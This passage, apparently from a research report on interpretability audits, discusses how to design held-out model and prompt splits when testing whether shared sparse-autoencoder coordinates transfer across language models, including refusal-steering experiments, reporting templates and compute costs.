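Counting findings instead of models can be misleading in the same way. An auditor investigated the same nine questions in two audio deepfake detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST. The detectors share the design of their later stages and were trained on the same labelled recordings, but AASIST starts with fixed sound filters and SSL-AASIST with a large pretrained speech model. Three findings from AASIST also held in SSL-AASIST, one held only under some conditions, and three reversed. The other two questions did not apply to SSL-AASIST. For example, it has no internal frequency axis, so the auditor could not ask which frequencies it relied on.

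In one of the reversals, AASIST relied about equally on its frequency and timing branches, while SSL-AASIST relied almost entirely on timing. To measure this, the auditor replaced a branch's activations with those from a recording of the opposite class. In SSL-AASIST's timing branch, this replacement had an effect of 0.895, but random values with the same mean and spread had an effect of 0.645, so only the remaining 0.25 could be due to the content of the activations.

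All nine findings come from one pair of models, so three out of nine is not an estimate of how often findings transfer. Another pair might agree on all nine questions or on none. The audit does show that a finding can reverse between two models that share much of their design and training data, so success on one target is only weak evidence of success on the next.

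## Judging whether a split is adequate

Few claims need every precaution described so far. Published guidance gives auditors little help choosing among them, because it mostly covers what to disclose. None of the requirement lists in the three papers below specifies which models or prompts to hold out.

### What published guidance requires

Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from econometrics. They want anyone who makes a causal claim about a model's internals to do five things:

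1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the identification strategy, which is the reasoning that leads from the data to the causal conclusion.
3. List the assumptions that this reasoning needs.
4. Test at least one of them.
5. Explain how the conclusion would change if a main assumption failed.

Their reason is that measuring an effect is not enough to explain it. If ablating a coordinate changes a model's behaviour, attributing the change to that coordinate also assumes that the dictionary divides the activations into parts the model uses.

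Lin and Liu looked for such disclosures in ten well-known papers, which they chose deliberately rather than at random. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They also report no such section in a larger set of 30, but the two coders for that set saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell what sections the papers contained.

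The norm has no rule about splits, but a split can make one of the listed assumptions true by design. In Wu and Che's refusal experiment, one assumption is that the coordinates were not chosen to suit the test requests. Using separate requests for the ranking and the test would make this assumption unnecessary. Another assumption is that Mistral and Qwen resemble the other models the claim covers, and splitting the prompts cannot remove it.

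Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state their claims more exactly by specifying the estimand (the quantity they want to know), the kinds of intervention relevant to it, and the equivalence class (the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well). For example, the average rise in Mistral's refusal rate on requests of this kind is a different estimand from the average rise in models from new developers, and the two need different splits. In their refusal example, a successful intervention does not support the claim that the effect extends to new jailbreaks.

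The equivalence class suggests a practical test for a split. The auditor lists the explanations that would predict the observed result and crosses out those that the design excludes. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 0.28 to 0.58, which might have happened because:

- the coordinates raise refusals in many models
- they happen to suit Mistral
- they happen to suit these 100 requests
- any push of that size raises refusals

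Keeping Mistral out of the ranking ensures that the coordinates were not chosen because they suit Mistral, though they may still suit it by chance. Using new requests would address the third explanation in the same way. No split can exclude the fourth explanation, because doing so requires control directions. A split is adequate when it excludes the explanations it was meant to exclude and all the remaining explanations support the claim.

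### What an audit report should include

Wu and Che provide a template for reporting each finding, with seven headings: the claim, the channel (atlas or residual), the evidence for what the coordinates mean, their decoder support, the difference in behaviour, the effect of intervening, and the scope (the panel, the audit corpus, the layer and any open caveats). In their ethics section, they also ask for the prompt construction and the criteria for selecting coordinates, but the template has no heading for either.

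The template also leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the split. The table lists what to add, with the entries that the refusal experiment on Mistral would have:

| Addition to the report | Entry for the refusal experiment |
|---|---|
| Stages the target stayed out of | Training the atlas, describing and ranking the coordinates; not reported for the strength |
| Known links between target and panel | Different developers; overlap in training data unknown |
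| Attachment text and penalty | Neutral text; amount and penalty reported only for the versions with planted objectives |
| Prompts used to choose and to test | The same 100 harmful requests |
| Settings tried | One, five and ten coordinates; strengths not reported |
| Control directions | None, but 100 benign prompts |
| Number of targets | Two, with panels that share three models |

With these lines, a reader could see at once that the experiment held out the model but not the requests.

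### The least split for each claim

A broader claim has more rival explanations, so it needs a stricter split:

| Claim | Least split that supports it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinate controls this model on familiar kinds of prompt | New test prompts; the target may be in the panel | Anything specific to this model is part of the claim |
| It controls this model across a whole behaviour | Test topics or datasets that no earlier stage used | A coordinate for one topic could otherwise pass |
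| It survives further fine-tuning of a known base model | New test prompts, and the new fine-tune outside the panel; the base may stay in | Shared ancestry is part of the claim |
| It controls a particular model from a new developer | The target's whole lineage outside the panel, neutral attachment text, new test prompts | A relative in the panel or the attachment could otherwise supply the effect |
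| The selection procedure works on new models in general | The same, repeated with a new dictionary for each of several lineages | A single success may depend on one panel or one target |
| The panel's dictionary fails to reconstruct something in the target | The target outside dictionary training, and new text for measuring the residual | The dictionary would otherwise learn to reconstruct it |
| A new model activates the same coordinates on the same text | The target outside dictionary training, and new text for the comparison | Without a claim about control, there are no behaviour prompts to separate |

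The table separates claims about a coordinate from claims about a procedure because each dictionary numbers its coordinates separately. When an auditor trains a new dictionary for each target, the results measure how well the selection procedure works. To test one coordinate in several new models, the auditor must attach them all to the same frozen dictionary.

Wu and Che's refusal results are therefore two trials of a procedure, each with a different set of ten coordinates. Each set has been tested in only one model outside its panel.

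### How two other studies held models out

As described earlier, Ognev and colleagues held out each of their four models in turn, and Kim and colleagues attached OLMo after training on four source models. Here is what each study kept separate from the target:

| Stage | Wu and Che, refusal | Ognev and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the method | Layer chosen in pilot runs on unnamed models | Settings compared on all four models | OLMo screened for compatibility |
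| Dictionary training | Target absent | Target absent | Target absent |
| Attachment | Decoder only, on separate text | Encoder and decoder, on the dictionary's training text | Encoder and decoder, on text from the training corpus |
| Choice of coordinates and strength | Coordinates ranked on the panel; choice of strength not reported | No steering of held-out models | No steering along coordinates |
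| Test | Refusals on the requests used for ranking | Reconstruction and agreement on new text | Agreement and reconstruction on new text |

A target can influence an audit before any training begins, as the row on design shows. The typical sizes of the activations in Ognev and colleagues' four models differ by up to a factor of a thousand. In an early version of their method, Gemma supplied 93% of the total score that decided which coordinates were active, so they rescaled each model's scores to prevent this. When they later held out Gemma, the method's design had already taken Gemma into account. This probably makes the method fit Gemma better, but it is unlikely to favour any particular coordinate.

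The attached models also differed in how closely they were related to the panel. Ognev and colleagues attached an instruction-tuned Llama, whose base model had helped train the dictionary, and Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer outside the panel. For each, the shared dictionary explained about 101% as much variance as the model's own dictionary, so having a parent in the panel gave no visible advantage in fit. Kim and colleagues attached ten further models, all from the developers of their four source models. These results show that the common space extends to other sizes and versions, but they provide little evidence about models from new developers.

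#### Why one study finds no gap

Kim and colleagues measured how much each pair of models overlapped in their 32 most active coordinates on the same text. A score of 0.6 means that two models share 24 of their 32 coordinates. Pairs of source models scored between 0.591 and 0.614, and pairs that included OLMo scored between 0.602 and 0.613, so OLMo agreed with the source models as well as they agreed with one another. In the atlas, by contrast, Qwen's unexplained variance rose from 0.53 to 0.73 when it was removed from the panel.

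The two studies measured different things. High overlap does not establish that the dictionary covers a new model. Suppose the new model represents numbers, nationalities and a concept that the panel lacks. Its encoder could activate the coordinates for numbers and nationalities correctly and score perfectly on overlap, while the missing concept would show up only as poorer reconstruction.

Kim and colleagues also trained for agreement when they attached OLMo. They rewarded its encoder for matching the average of the four source models on each text, as well as for preserving OLMo's own activations. Their sparse autoencoder then left 10.6% of the variance in OLMo's converted activations unexplained, compared with 13.2% to 14.5% for the models it was trained on. The autoencoder fit OLMo best even though it wasn't trained on OLMo, probably because pulling OLMo towards the average removed some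 of its peculiarities.

In other measurements from the same study, holding a model out made only a small difference. The common space preserved 76.9% of the variance in OLMo's normalised activations when OLMo was included in training, and 73.4% when it was added later. The other four models lost between 1.2 and 2.2 percentage points when left out. Holding OLMo out therefore doesn't explain most of its poor fit. OLMo's activations have 4,096 entries, while the common space has only 3,072.

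Replacing OLMo's activations with the shared dictionary's reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 0.40 nats, the largest rise of the five models. But OLMo's loss also rose the most when each model used its own dictionary. Using the shared dictionary instead of its own added 0.27 nats to OLMo's loss, within the range of 0.11 to 0.29 for the source models, so even on this measure OLMo does not stand out from them.

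The same pattern appears for images. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary on three vision models. Its shared part explained about 54% of the variance in those models and 50% in CLIP, which they had left out of the training.

The larger gap in the atlas probably comes in good part from fitting only a decoder, which leaves the target's own activations out of the code. The details of attachment can also matter a lot. Ognev and colleagues attached Qwen3.5-2B to one frozen dictionary in two ways, then tested it with Qwen3.5 alone determining the active coordinates. The dictionary explained only 35% of Qwen3.5's variance if the panel had always determined the coordinates during attachment, but 78% if Qwen3.5 had determined them alone half the time.

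The compatibility screen must also have hidden some large gaps, since Kim and colleagues rejected five of their nine candidates, including a Mistral and a Gemma. The atlas study includes models from both families, but the screen would not have predicted its results. Mistral attached to the atlas with less damage than Qwen, even though the Mistral in the screen was rejected and the Qwen passed easily.

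A direct comparison would require attaching OLMo to Kim and colleagues' space with a decoder alone and computing the code from the four source models. If a large gap then appeared, the method of attachment would explain most of the disagreement. Neither small gap is evidence that the shared coordinates can or cannot control a held-out model, because these studies did not steer their held-out models along them.

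### A full plan for six models

Suppose an auditor has six models, A to F, each from a separate lineage, and wants to know whether coordinates chosen on a panel raise refusals in new models. This is a question about the procedure for choosing coordinates, so the auditor repeats that procedure six times, leaving out a different model each time. In round 1, for example, the auditor leaves out A and trains on the other five.

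Before round 1, the auditor fixes the dictionary size, the layer, the number of coordinates, the controls and the result that would count as a failure. These settings should come from published work or from pilot runs on unrelated models. A pilot on model C would influence round 3, where C is the target.

The auditor also divides 400 harmful requests by topic into 150 for discovery, 50 for tuning and 200 for the test, and keeps this division in every round. Each round then goes as follows:

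| Step | Models used | Text or prompts | Frozen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train the dictionary | Panel | Web text, part 1 | Encoder, panel decoders and numbering |
| 2. Choose ten coordinates | Panel | Discovery requests | The list of ten |
| 3. Describe them | Panel | Web text, part 2 | The descriptions |
| 4. Set the strength rule and the scoring | Panel | Tuning requests | Both rules |
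| 5. Attach the target | Panel and target | Web text, part 3, without harmful requests | The target decoder |
| 6. Test | Target | Test requests and 100 benign prompts | The results |

Attachment comes late in this plan, so the auditor can finish choosing coordinates before anyone sees how the target represents them. The auditor also doesn't read any test results until round 6 is over, because a disappointing result for A could lead to changes in the later rounds.

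For each target, the auditor compares the chosen coordinates with 19 random directions and 19 sets of ten other coordinates, all scaled to the same length. The auditor also tests the target's own refusal direction, computed from the discovery requests after the main test, to show how large an effect is possible. These 39 runs, the main test and an unsteered run make 41 runs per target. With 200 requests per run, that is 8,200 answers per target and 49,200 across all targets.

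#### What the full plan costs

The plan requires six dictionaries. With 65,536 coordinates and activations of about 4,000 numbers, each five-model dictionary has about 2.6 billion parameters. If the auditor trained them one after another, each model would process the training text five times. If the auditor trained all six side by side on the same text, each model would process it only once, but the training would take more memory. The auditor can also reduce the work by describing only the 60 chosen coordinates.

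At a smaller scale, Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary for four models of one to two billion parameters on a single graphics processor. They report about four hours for the final run, but they also report 62 passes over the data at about 11 minutes each, which comes to more than 11 hours. The four hours match the last 22 passes, after a restart, so the longer figure is probably the right one for planning. Six such dictionaries would take nearly three days, and longer with a fifth model in each panel.

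Six targets would give a usable but rough estimate. If effects vary between targets as much as the earlier calculation assumed, with a standard deviation of 0.21, the 95% margin of error for the average rise in the refusal rate is about 0.22. The confidence interval around an average rise of 0.27 would then narrowly exclude zero. The real uncertainty is larger because any two panels share four of their five models.

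The plan also makes it possible to measure leakage directly, as proposed earlier, because each model is the target in one round and a panel member in the other five. The extra steering runs should wait until the main results are final.

### A cheaper plan

The auditor could instead train two dictionaries, one on models A, B and C and the other on D, E and F, and use each to audit the three models outside its panel. The auditor still tests all six models as held-out targets, and the prompts, controls and order of steps stay the same. The two dictionaries contain six encoder-decoder pairs in total, compared with 30 in the full plan, so they have about a fifth as many parameters to train.

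This version does not support the claim that the selection procedure works on new models in general. The auditor runs the procedure only twice, so the six results are not six independent trials. If the ranking picks poor coordinates from D, E and F, the results for A, B and C will all be worse. Panels of three also cancel out less of what is specific to each model than larger panels do.

In return, the lower-compute plan tests the same ten coordinates in three unfamiliar models, which the full plan does not. An auditor who already has a dictionary and wants to know how far to trust its refusal coordinates may prefer this test even if compute is plentiful.

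If the claim concerns only models A to F, one dictionary trained on all six is enough. The auditor then holds out only the prompts and makes no claim about a seventh model.

### Do strict splits waste scarce models?

An auditor might object that there are too few suitable models to leave any out. Models of similar size from separate lineages are scarce, and Kim and colleagues could use only four of the nine candidates they screened. The dictionary may miss concepts from any model left out of the panel. The test may also be too pessimistic, because it measures a five-model dictionary when the auditor intends to use a six-model one.

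The objection is right about narrow claims. If a company audits only its own model and wants to know whether a coordinate controls that model, it gains nothing by leaving the model out of the panel. It should include the model in the panel or train a dictionary on it alone, and keep the test prompts separate either way. Leaving the model out would make the dictionary worse and test something other than what the company wants to know.

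For broader claims, the auditor can hold a model out for testing and still use it to build a dictionary. In the full plan, every model belongs to five of the six panels, and after the last round the auditor can train a seventh dictionary on all six models for everyday use. The six tests are evidence about the procedure that produced this dictionary, and probably give a slightly pessimistic estimate of how well it works. They don't validate its individual coordinates, which nobody has tested on a model outside the panel.

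The loss from using a smaller panel may be modest, as Ognev and colleagues found when they measured reconstruction in small models. The loss could be greater for a behaviour that only one model in the panel represents well.

An auditor can also freeze the dictionary, the coordinates and the test plan, then use the next model released by an unfamiliar developer as the target. This provides a target without removing a model from the panel, but the release must come after the freeze. Ognev and colleagues describe Hunyuan-1.8B as released after they trained their dictionary, but their reference list dates the model to 2025, and they trained with a software build from April 2026. They did not use Hunyuan to train the dictionary, but the model was probably available while they were designing the method. Depositing the frozen files in a dated public archive before the release would show that the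 files came first.
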